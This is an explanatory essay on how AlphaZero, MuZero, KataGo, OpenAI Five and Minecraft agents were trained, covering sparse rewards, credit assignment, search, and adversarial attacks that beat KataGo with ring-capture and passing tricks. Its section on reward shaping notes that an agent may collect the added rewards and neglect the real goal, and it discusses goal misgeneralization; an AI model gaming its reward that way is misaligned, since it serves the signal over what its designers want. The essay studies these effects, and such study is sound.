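# How AlphaZero, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar and Minecraft agents were trained to win

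## Why a reward for winning is hard to learn from

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. Researchers have long used games as test problems because games take little computing power to run and their rules determine who has won. The best-known results include AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go; OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team battle game Dota 2 in 2019; AlphaStar, which reached professional level at the strategy game StarCraft II; and two agents for the open-ended building game Minecraft, Video PreTraining (VPT) and Dreamer, whose developers trained them to work towards diamonds.

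In all of these games, the outcome the designers want comes late, and a beginner may never reach it. A reward given only for that outcome is called a sparse reward because it is zero except at rare events, such as the end of a match. A sparse reward matches the designers' goal exactly, but it gives a learning algorithm very little information to learn from. The developers of these agents dealt with this problem in quite different ways.

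### Policies, returns and values

The learner is called an agent, and what it acts on is its environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward. The agent's policy is the function that maps what it observes to probabilities over actions. Training changes this function, which in these systems is a neural network.

One complete run, such as a match, is an episode. What the agent should maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook on reinforcement learning, write it as

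Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ below 1, a reward counts for less the later it arrives. This does more than keep endless sums finite. Sutton and Barto set as an exercise the case of a robot that earns +1 for leaving a maze and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, leaving after an hour earns exactly as much as leaving after a minute, so the reward gives the robot no reason to get any faster.

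A value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return from a given position. In chess the natural rewards are +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, so the undiscounted value of a position is the probability of winning from it minus the probability of losing. This lets the agent judge a position long before the game is decided. Under the Bellman equation, the value of a position equals the expected next reward plus the discount factor γ times the expected value of the next position. An algorithm can therefore use its estimate for the next position to correct its estimate for the current one without waiting for the game to end, a method called bootstrapping. Over many games, bootstrapping spreads information about wins from final positions back to earlier and earlier ones, but it introduces some error while the later estimates are still wrong.

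An action's advantage is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the position. It measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice there. Many training algorithms raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the rest.

### Meeting the reward at all

The exploration problem is the difficulty of reaching the reward at all. A network with random initial weights acts more or less at random. If no random sequence of actions ends in success, every return is zero and the algorithm has no basis for preferring one action to another. Sutton and Barto recall that Marvin Minsky called this aimless wandering the "plateau problem" as early as 1961. The problem can also sustain itself, because the agent's own behavior produces its training data, so a poor policy yields uninformative episodes that do little to improve it.

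Information theory puts a number on the shortage. If an agent succeeds with probability p, one pass-or-fail result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. The essay *bits per sample*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, applies the formula to language models, but it holds just as well for games. At p = 0.5 a result carries 1 bit. At p = 0.001 it carries about 0.011 bits, and at p = 0.000001 about 0.00002. Even these averages flatter the situation, because the information comes in lumps. At one success in a thousand, each failure is worth little more than 0.001 bits, while the rare success is worth about 10. Most batches of training games therefore contain almost nothing, and the occasional one gives the network a violent jerk.

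Two-player games have a large advantage here over single-player ones. An agent that plays an equal opponent wins about half its games, whatever its level, so p stays near the point where each result is most informative. Minecraft's difficulty does not adjust to the player's skill, so for a beginner looking for a diamond, p starts very close to zero.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) cautions that H(p) is a ceiling on what an agent could learn from a result, that a score for partial success can carry more than one bit, and that some bits are far more useful than others. It also cites DeepMind's Go and Atari agents as cases where reinforcement learning went well beyond human skill in a narrow task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, argues that a few bits may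 be enough to improve a model that is already competent, because a win-or-lose result bears directly on the task, while most of what a network learns by predicting human text does not. The essay acknowledges that learning is harder for agents that begin from nothing, since they must learn everything from the reward, including skills such as perception that a human already has when starting a new game.

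The chance of earning a reward through random play falls quickly as the number of required steps grows. Suppose, for example, that an agent is rewarded only for obtaining the last item in a chain of twelve, each made from the one before. At each step, random play has a 1 in 10 chance of producing the next item; otherwise the episode ends. The chance of obtaining the last item is then 0.1¹², or one in 10¹². If each episode takes twenty minutes of game time, the agent would play for an average of about 38 million years before its first reward.

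If the same game instead gives a reward for every item, one try in ten earns a reward from the start, and each result carries about 0.47 bits of information. Even if the agent needs a hundred rewarded tries to make a step reliable, the first step takes only about 1,000 tries. The agent then reaches the second item in one try in ten, and so on, so the whole chain takes about 12,000 tries.

The example assumes that random play reaches the first item one time in ten. The odds can be lower in a real game, and extra rewards help only if the agent sometimes reaches them by chance. In OpenAI's VPT experiments, the researchers rewarded each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, but an agent that started from random weights never learned to collect even logs, the first item in the chain.

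### Working out which actions earned it

Even when the agent wins, it is hard to tell which of its actions deserve the credit. An agent may win despite blunders that the opponent failed to punish, or lose despite playing some excellent moves. Working out which earlier actions caused a later reward is called credit assignment. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small example in which the agent makes several choices, but only the first determines whether it will reach the reward. The result alone doesn't show that the first choice was the one that mattered. The value of an action can also depend on what the agent does later. For example, picking up a key achieves nothing unless the agent goes on to open the door.

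The result of one long game is a noisy measure of whether any single move helped, and the basic remedy is to average over many games. If a move raises the chance of winning from 50% to 51%, it takes about 20,000 games with the move and another 20,000 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors. In practice, a neural network needs fewer games because it pools evidence from similar positions, and a good value function can register an improvement within a few moves.

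Longer games make a reward for winning harder to learn from. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives a typical length of 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go. (OpenAI's earlier figure of under 40 for chess probably counts a move by each side as one.) A Dota 2 match lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, which comes to about 20,000 steps. Crafting diamond tools in Minecraft takes a proficient human over 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at VPT's rate of 20 a second. The last column below divides one bit, the most information a single result can carry, by the number of decisions.

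| Game | Decisions in one episode | Bits per decision, if half of all episodes succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 80 | 0.0125 |
| Go | about 150 | 0.0067 |
| Dota 2 | about 20,000 | 0.00005 |
| Minecraft, diamond pickaxe | about 24,000 | 0.00004 |

The Minecraft figure is far too generous, because a beginner succeeds less than half the time. The games' decisions also differ in importance. When announcing OpenAI Five, OpenAI (2018) observed that almost every move in chess or Go is strategic, while most single actions in Dota 2 have only a minor effect. Credit for a Dota 2 result must therefore be divided among thousands of small actions, many of which hardly matter, rather than among the few dozen important moves of a chess game.

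In a long match, discounting greatly reduces the weight of a win at the end. During one training run, OpenAI raised the discount factor γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, so that a future reward lost half its weight over five minutes instead of 46 seconds. At the lower setting, a win 20,000 steps away has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is effectively zero. At the higher setting, it has a weight of about 0.0025. Even then, an agent early in a match would give far more weight to a modest reward in the next minute than to winning.

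Berner and colleagues tested how far ahead their algorithm could usefully take rewards into account. They defined the horizon as H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds, and γ is the discount factor. They took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with various horizons. Longer horizons raised its win rate, with diminishing gains, up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes. They concluded that the algorithm could assign credit over such periods, which was more than many researchers had expected of it. But the agent was also rewarded for many events during the game, so the experiment does not show whether the final result alone would have been enough.

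### Four kinds of help

Self-play means training an agent on games against current or past copies of itself. The opponents start as weak as the agent and improve as it does, so its chance of winning stays near one half and the difficulty rises with its skill. Self-play works only if two beginners can play a game through to a result, and it doesn't help in tasks without an opponent.

Reward shaping adds rewards for intermediate events to make a sparse objective easier to learn. A milestone reward is a shaped reward that the agent receives once for each item on the way to a final item, as in the twelve-item chain. Shaping eases both difficulties because the agent reaches rewards more easily and receives them sooner after the actions that earned them. However, the agent may learn to collect the extra rewards and neglect the goal. One family of added rewards, known as potential-based shaping,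 provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

In behavioral cloning, developers train a policy to imitate people by predicting the actions they took in recorded play, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. An agent that starts with this behavior wanders much less aimlessly than one that starts with random key presses. Later training can erase the behavior before it has helped the agent earn a reward. To limit this, developers may add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving its action probabilities away from those of a reference policy, such as the cloned one.

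A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next in a game. The agent can practice inside these predictions, so it gets many more trials from each hour of real play. But a person or an agent must first collect the data that the network learns from, and a network trained on data without diamonds is unlikely to predict correctly how to get one in Minecraft.

Imitation and reward shaping use human knowledge of the game. Both are priors, a term for anything that favors some behaviors before the agent gets feedback on whether it won. Scripts for parts of the game and known rules are also priors. Self-play and learned world models don't require human knowledge, although developers often combine them with it.

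### What the designers want and what the agent pursues

This kind of help creates a gap between the win objective and the training signal. The win objective is the outcome the designers want, either winning the match or obtaining the final item. The training signal is the set of numbers the learning algorithm optimizes, including rewards, imitation losses and penalties. Berner and colleagues wanted to maximize the probability of beating professional players, but they write that "in practice" they maximized a reward function with additional signals for such things as deaths and collecting resources.

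Sutton and Barto think such additions are usually a mistake. They argue that the reward should specify what the designer wants, not how to get it. A chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one also rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them while losing the game. They suggest putting knowledge about how to play in the initial policy or value function.

Yet they also report experiments showing that an agent with limited computing power, information or time can sometimes come closer to the designer's goal by learning to pursue a different one. They compare this with evolution. Animals could not evolve a direct sense of nutritional value, so they evolved a liking for certain tastes instead. That liking worked well enough in the environments where it evolved, but it can work badly elsewhere. Whether a shaped reward helps or harms thus depends on the agent and the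 game, and has to be judged case by case.

The learned goal is the outcome that a trained agent's behavior is directed at. It may differ from both the win objective and the training signal. If two outcomes always occurred together in training, such as winning the match and destroying the enemy's buildings, the rewards did not favor a policy directed at one over a policy directed at the other. When an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but directs them at the wrong outcome, researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

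AlphaZero, OpenAI Five, AlphaStar, VPT and Dreamer each raise three separate questions: what the designers wanted, what the algorithm optimized and what the finished agent pursued. Documents can settle the first two. The third is harder because the same policy can be optimal for many different rewards, as Sutton and Barto point out when they discuss recovering an expert's reward from the expert's behavior. Watching an agent win therefore does not show that winning is its goal. Better evidence comes from positions in which winning and the other candidate goals call for different actions.

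## AlphaZero: training on win, draw or loss alone

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules and the results of games against itself. DeepMind developed it in stages, and the company's first Go program depended heavily on human play. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) introduced that program, AlphaGo, which combined a policy network that proposed moves with a value network that estimated who would win. The team trained the policy network to predict human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server, then improved it with reinforcement learning against earlier versions of itself. They trained the value network to predict the winners of the policy network's games. In March 2016 a later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

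*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which, unlike AlphaGo, did not learn from human games. It started with random weights and at first played random moves. A single network replaced AlphaGo's two. Its only input was the last eight board positions and whose turn it was, without AlphaGo's hand-made features. The developers also removed the rapid simulated games that had helped AlphaGo judge positions.

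Later that year, Silver, Hubert and colleagues applied almost the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They called this version AlphaZero, and *Science* published the work in 2018. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, which was enough because its Go games had no draws. AlphaZero instead estimated the expected result, counting a draw as 0. AlphaGo Zero also let a new network generate training games only after it won more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network.

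### The training loop

Both programs repeat the same cycle over millions of games:

1. The network takes in a position s. It outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the final result for the player to move.
2. A tree search, guided by p and v, examines hundreds of continuations and produces a second set of move probabilities, π, which usually favors stronger moves than p does.
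3. The program draws a move from π and plays it. It then does the same for the other side, with the same network.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
5. The program stores s, π and z for every position in the game. The sign of z depends on whose turn it was.
6. A training process samples stored positions at random and adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce a loss. Later games use the updated network.

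The loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, called the cross-entropy, is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the network to output immediately the probabilities that the search needed hundreds of evaluations to find. The third discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from memorizing its training games. Its coefficient, c, was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero.

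The result z does not appear in the second term, so a win does not directly make the winner's moves more likely. Simpler algorithms make every move the winner played more likely, including blunders. In AlphaZero, a win directly raises only the value estimates of the winner's positions. A move becomes more likely when the search, using those estimates, gives it a higher probability than the network did.

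### How the search chooses moves

The method is called Monte Carlo tree search. For every move a from every position s in its tree, the program keeps three main numbers: the visit count N(s,a), the average value Q(s,a) of the positions it has evaluated after that move, and the probability P(s,a) that the network gave the move. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score,

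Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Σ_b N(s,b) is the total number of visits to all moves from s, and c, a different constant from the one in the loss, controls how much the search explores. The first part of the score favors moves that have turned out well so far. The second favors moves the network gives a high probability, but it shrinks as the search visits them, so the search tries other moves too.

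When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program adds it to the tree. If the game is over there, the program uses the real result instead of v. It then goes back along the path, adds one to each visit count and includes the new value in each average. The sign alternates from one move to the next, because a gain for one player is a loss for the other. At the end, the search probabilities are

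π(a) = N(s,a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s,b)^(1/τ)

With the temperature τ set to 1, π is each move's share of the visits. As τ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the most visited move. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves to produce varied positions, and a value close to 0 after that.

### A search worked by hand

Suppose White has only two legal moves, a quiet move and checkmate. The network gives the quiet move a probability of 0.7 and checkmate 0.3, because it has not yet learned to recognize the pattern. Suppose also that c = 1 and that the network rates every position after the quiet move as even, so v = 0. In the first simulation both moves score zero, and the program breaks the tie by choosing the more probable one.

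| Simulation | Score of quiet move | Score of checkmate | Move followed | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Quiet move | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Quiet move | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.42 | Checkmate | +1 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.26 | Checkmate | +1 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 1.11 | Checkmate | +1 |

In the third simulation, for example, the moves have two visits in total, so the checkmate scores 0.3 × √2 / 1 = 0.42 and the quiet move scores 0.7 × √2 / 3 = 0.33. The program chooses the checkmate, finds that the game is over and records a value of +1. From then on the checkmate has Q = 1, and the search keeps returning to it.

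After ten simulations, the quiet move has two visits and the checkmate has eight. The network gave these moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The search probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, and these become the training target. The network computes a raw score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to a move's raw score is p − π, the network's probability minus the search probability, which is +0.5 for the quiet move and −0.5 for the checkmate. Changing the raw scores by one step of size 1 against these slopes would raise the checkmate's probability from 0.30 to 0.54. In practice the steps are smaller, and they change weights that also affect every other position.

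If the program had lacked the rule that checkmate ends the game, and the network had rated that position as even too, the ten visits would have split seven to three. The target would then have equaled the network's existing probabilities, and the network would have learned nothing new about these moves from the search.

The result also affects earlier moves. Suppose Black, one move earlier, can make a blunder that allows the checkmate. As a search from that position explores White's replies, most visits go to the checkmate, and Black's average value for the blunder falls towards −1. The search shifts its visits to Black's other moves, and training makes the blunder less likely. Training also lowers v for Black in similar positions, so later searches can avoid the danger more moves in advance, without reaching the checkmate.

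### One result, but a target at every move

The results alone contain very little information. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games, and each result carried at most one bit, for a total of at most about 0.6 megabytes. That is less than one photo from most phones. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the target for the value estimate as "only one noisy binary result per entire game".

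However, the search also handles much of the credit assignment, because it gives every position its own target probabilities. A Go game of 150 moves provides 150 such targets, each based on 1,600 simulations in AlphaGo Zero's case. If 50 of them differ strongly from p, training changes the network's move probabilities most in those 50 positions and leaves the others roughly as they were.

The additional information comes from the rules and the network's value estimates. The search uses the rules to determine exactly where each move leads and who has won when the game is over. The value estimates apply what the network learned from earlier games to similar positions in the search. Using these estimates is a form of bootstrapping, so values tend to become accurate first for positions near the end of a game.

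DeepMind measured how much search adds to a fully trained network. The largest AlphaGo Zero network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. A gap of 200 Elo points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. Even after full training, then, the search probabilities π contained a great deal that the network had not learned to reproduce in p.

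But search cannot replace games. If the network wrongly rates a type of position as winning, the search will favor moves that lead there, and training will make those moves more likely. The mistake may show up only when the program plays those positions out and loses. Wu notes that larger searches give better move targets but leave time for fewer games, and so fewer results. In his Go program, KataGo, he ran a full search on only a quarter of the turns and a quick one on the rest, and he trained only on the fully searched positions. Without this change, shorter test runs needed about 1.37 times as much training to reach the same strength.

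### The size of the training runs

DeepMind reported two runs of AlphaGo Zero, and one run of AlphaZero for each game. In the table, a block is a group of layers in the network.

| Run | Games against itself | Training steps | Positions per step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 20 blocks | 4.9 million | 700,000 | 2,048 | 3 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 29 million | 3.1 million | 2,048 | 40 days |
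| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 700,000 | 4,096 | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 700,000 | 4,096 | 12 hours |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 700,000 | 4,096 | 34 hours |

AlphaZero's training times are short because DeepMind used so many machines. DeepMind generated the games on 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and trained the network on 64 newer ones. The nine hours of chess training would have taken about five years on a single chip. AlphaZero also used 800 simulations per move, half as many as AlphaGo Zero.

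After three days of training, the smaller AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero played 100-game matches against leading programs in chess, shogi and Go. It beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo at shogi with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. At Go, it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its strength came from choosing which positions to examine.

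The training method worked for all three games, but each trained network could play only one of them well. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book about reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

### The same network trained on human games

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's 20-block design to predict moves in an archive of human games. It predicted professional players' moves with 54.3% accuracy, against 49.0% for the network trained by self-play. It also played better early in training, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within the first 24 hours and ended up much stronger.

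In the paper's data, the self-trained network predicted the winners of professional games more accurately than the human-trained one, with a mean squared error of 0.177 compared with 0.207. The paper's text says the human-trained network was better at this too.

This comparison shows that imitating people more accurately does not necessarily make a program stronger. It does not show that human games are useless as a starting point, because the human-trained network never went on to learn from self-play. AlphaGo Master provides a closer test. It used the same algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human data and kept AlphaGo's hand-made features and rapid simulated games. Master beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost 89–11 to the 40-block AlphaGo Zero. This match does not isolate the effect of the human data either, because the programs differed in several other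 ways.

The results show that Go, chess and shogi programs can learn without human games. In the first comparison, human data gave a head start of about a day at most, which DeepMind could easily give up.

### The help that AlphaZero kept

AlphaZero still had several kinds of built-in knowledge, the most important being the exact rules of the game. The program used them to simulate the results of legal moves, running 800 simulations for each move it played, or about 64,000 in a chess game of 80 moves. It also used the rules to score exactly any finished games that the search reached, and to remove illegal moves from the network's output. In chess, the network's input included details such as castling rights and how often a position had occurred.

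AlphaZero's network took in a position as a stack of board-sized grids and applied the same pattern detectors to every part of the board. This suits Go especially well, because Go's rules are the same everywhere. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero did not train on rotated and reflected copies of each position, because chess and shogi lack these symmetries.

Random noise kept the search from ignoring moves that the network had wrongly dismissed. If the network in the worked example gave checkmate a probability of only 0.001, the search would not try it until the quiet move had 999 visits, so a search of 800 simulations would never find it. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero computed the probabilities at the start of each search as

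P(s,a) = 0.75 pₐ + 0.25 ηₐ

where η is a random set of probabilities that favors a few moves at a time. If the noise raised the checkmate to 0.02, the search would try it after 49 visits to the quiet move and then quickly concentrate on it. AlphaZero used the same kind of noise and adjusted it to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

Every game also had to end, so AlphaGo Zero stopped Go games after at most 722 moves and scored the board with a version of the rules that a computer can apply to any final position. Even random play therefore produced a winner, so the network could learn from the first games. AlphaZero declared overlong chess and shogi games drawn, which gave the network less to learn from, although even random players sometimes reach checkmate by chance.

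Together with self-play, these features largely remove the exploration problem. The two sides must also have exactly opposed interests. Silver and colleagues say their approach is most directly suited to two-sided games in which both players can see everything. A game like Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate, raises further problems.

### MuZero: learning the rules for the search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, DeepMind's next program, which replaced the simulator in the search with a world model made of three functions. The first converts the real position into an internal state, a set of numbers. The second takes an internal state and a possible move, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward. The third outputs p and v for an internal state, much as AlphaZero's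 network does for a position. The search uses the same scoring rule as AlphaZero's, with c starting at 1.25 and rising only slightly, but it runs on these internal states without using the rules about what a move does.

To train the model, the program takes a position from a past game and feeds in the five moves that actually followed. At each step k it compares the predicted reward r, value v and move probabilities p with the observed reward u, the final result z and the search probabilities π from the real game:

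l = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₖ, rₖ) + lᵛ(zₖ, vₖ) + lᵖ(πₖ, pₖ) ] + c‖θ‖²

The internal state needs to keep only what helps to predict rewards, results and good moves. No term in the training loss requires it to look like a chessboard or to contain enough information to reconstruct one.

After a million training steps, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested whether errors in MuZero's model would add up in longer searches. They gave MuZero up to ten seconds per move in Go, a hundred times as long as in training, and it still played as well as AlphaZero, which used the true rules. On Atari games, where MuZero set a new record for average performance, longer searches helped much less. The researchers suggest the model may be less accurate there.

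During training, the rules of the real game still determined which moves were legal in the current position, when play ended and who had won. Within the search, MuZero had to learn that illegal moves never occur and that nothing changes after the game is over. Its success shows that the search does not need a perfect simulator if the agent can play millions of real games and learn a substitute from them.

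### What KataGo's extra targets add

AlphaZero learns only from who won a game of Go and ignores other information in the final position, such as the score, which is the difference between the points that each player owns. A player can lose an otherwise good game by misjudging one corner, and the result alone does not identify which part of the board was responsible.

Wu therefore trained KataGo to predict the owner of every point on the board and the final score, as well as the winner. For ownership he added the term

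−w Σ_l Σ_p o(l,p) log ô(l,p)

to the loss. Here o(l,p) is 1 if player p owns point l at the end, 0 if the opponent does and 0.5 if they share it, ô is the network's prediction, and w is a small weight. On a full-size board this gives 361 answers per game instead of one, although the answers for neighboring points are often the same. If the network misjudged a corner, the largest errors appear at the points in that corner, so training corrects the judgment that was wrong. Two further terms reward the network for predicting the exact score and for coming close to it.

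Wu tested these targets by removing them in runs of about two days. Without them, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength, the largest effect of any component he removed. The targets were still helping at the end of the runs, when KataGo played at about the level of a human professional. Another target, the opponent's next move, reduced the training needed by a further factor of about 1.3. KataGo's main run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. It surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero's method, with about a fiftieth of the computation, thanks to these targets and many other improvements.

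Training on results alone was thus enough for Go, but inefficient. KataGo started from random play and used no human games, so the help came from a person's understanding of how Go is scored. The new targets are predictions, not rewards. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of attacks on KataGo, explains that the program uses its predictions of ownership and of the opponent's next move only to speed up training, not to choose moves. A separate term in its search makes KataGo slightly favor winning by more points.

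AlphaZero's reward depends only on the game's result, but its network learns to match the search probabilities as well as the result. KataGo adds further predictions, which developers can do while still rewarding the agent only for winning. Wu expects the technique to help whenever an outcome consists of smaller events or closely follows from them. This is true of Go, where the score is a sum over the board. Chess has no equally natural breakdown, since a player can be far ahead in pieces and still be checkmated.

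## What Go and chess agents trained only on results pursue

AlphaZero's reward depends only on who won, but the trained program may pursue other things that usually accompany winning in games between two copies of a strong player, such as a larger score, more pieces or safer groups of stones. Evidence about which of these a program pursues comes from its play in won positions where extra points are worthless, its play against opponents unlike any in training, and the internal workings of its network. Much of this evidence concerns KataGo and the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, two programs based on AlphaZero's method that anyone can download and examine.

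### Winning by half a point

Michael Redmond, a professional Go player who reviewed AlphaGo's games against itself, often found the leading side losing points carelessly near the end. A lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points would shrink to half a point, the smallest possible margin, but never turn into a loss.

Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, a post on the website of the Go program SmartGo, points out that AlphaGo optimizes its chance of winning rather than its margin. Suppose one move gives a 99% chance of winning by half a point, another gives a 95% chance of winning by twenty points, and any loss is by half a point. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the expected results are 0.98 and 0.90, so AlphaGo should choose the first move. A player trying to maximize the expected margin would choose the second, which averages about 19 points compared with 0.5 for the first.

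This trade-off explains cautious play, but not Redmond's examples, in which the moves that lost points did not make the win any safer. Those moves occur because every move that is certain to win has the same value, +1, so training does not correct a habit of wasting points in won positions. A program that had learned to pursue territory would have kept the points.

Playing without regard to the margin looks worse when the program is behind. Lee Sedol won the fourth game of his 2016 match against AlphaGo, and Kierulf describes how AlphaGo's play deteriorated once its chance of winning had dropped. Moves 87 and 161, for example, were threats that Lee could easily refute, and they lost points or future opportunities. A human player in trouble would usually try to stay close and wait for a mistake, but a program gets no direct reward for staying close if a one-point loss counts the same as a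 fifty-point loss.

Wu gave KataGo a small additional reason to care about the score. For a final margin of x points, its search maximizes the expected value of

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

where sign(x) is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin that the network predicts when the search begins. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that. The arctangent flattens out far from x₀, so KataGo gains from simple, likely improvements to the score but not much from long shots at a huge win.

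In the example above, with x₀ = 10, c = 0.4 and a full-size board, the half-point win has a utility of about 0.86 and the twenty-point win about 1.01, so KataGo would take the riskier move. Near x₀, one more point of score adds about as much utility as two-thirds of a percentage point of winning chance.

Wu's stated purpose was to make KataGo more useful for analyzing human games and for handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. A student reviewing an endgame wants to know which move was worth more, even if the game was already decided. In a handicap game, the stronger side plays from behind, as AlphaGo did against Lee. Wu also notes that the score lets KataGo learn from positions where the winner is already clear.

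### A weak player that beats KataGo

In self-play, a program trains only on positions that it and its past versions tend to create. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find positions outside that range. In their method, called victim-play, this adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not access its weights.

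AlphaZero's search predicts the opponent's replies with the program's own network. The adversary's search used KataGo's network for KataGo's turns, so it could find moves that were bad in general but good against KataGo. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game to the finished KataGo, it started against early versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. It then played the final version, which was allowed more and more search.

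The first adversary exploited the rules for scoring a finished game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and people then agree on which stones are dead. Under the computer rules used in KataGo's training, a few stray enemy stones can stop an area from counting as territory, even if people would agree they were dead. The adversary left such stones on the board, waited for KataGo to pass, and then passed too. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

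The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and trained a second adversary with 14% as much computation as KataGo's training had used. A visit in the table is one simulation in KataGo's search. The ban applied only in the first two rows.

| KataGo's search per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% | 1,052 |
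| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with somewhat more than 128 visits. The adversary is a poor Go player that lost to a novice on the research team and ranked at about a beginner's level on a public server.

The adversary wins by capturing groups that form a ring. In Go, connected stones of one color make up a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary sets up a small group that looks dead, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then slowly surrounds the ring. In one game it began surrounding the ring at move 74, and until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a typical game, and the estimate often drops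 sharply only one move before the capture.

More search helps KataGo avoid losing moves, but not always. In ten decisive positions from games against an earlier adversary, KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. The finished adversary set traps that took longer to close. In five positions from games KataGo had lost to it, KataGo still chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits.

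One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. People have also beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other strong programs with the same method. Most self-play programs get no reward for a larger score, so KataGo's score utility is unlikely to be the cause of this weakness.

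### Defenses that hold until the next attack

From December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. This made KataGo nearly immune to the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was longer training on ring positions, which they tested by attacking later KataGo networks. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat an adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network instead processes the board in small neighborhoods and combines the results.

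All three defended programs still lost to new ring attacks, in 56%, 42% and 78% of games respectively at 65,536 visits per move. The program from the nine rounds could reliably beat every adversary it had trained against, but not a new variation that would be no harder for people to answer.

Another adversary beat one of the retrained KataGo networks without using a ring, winning 91% of games at 512 visits. It set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from taking one back. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

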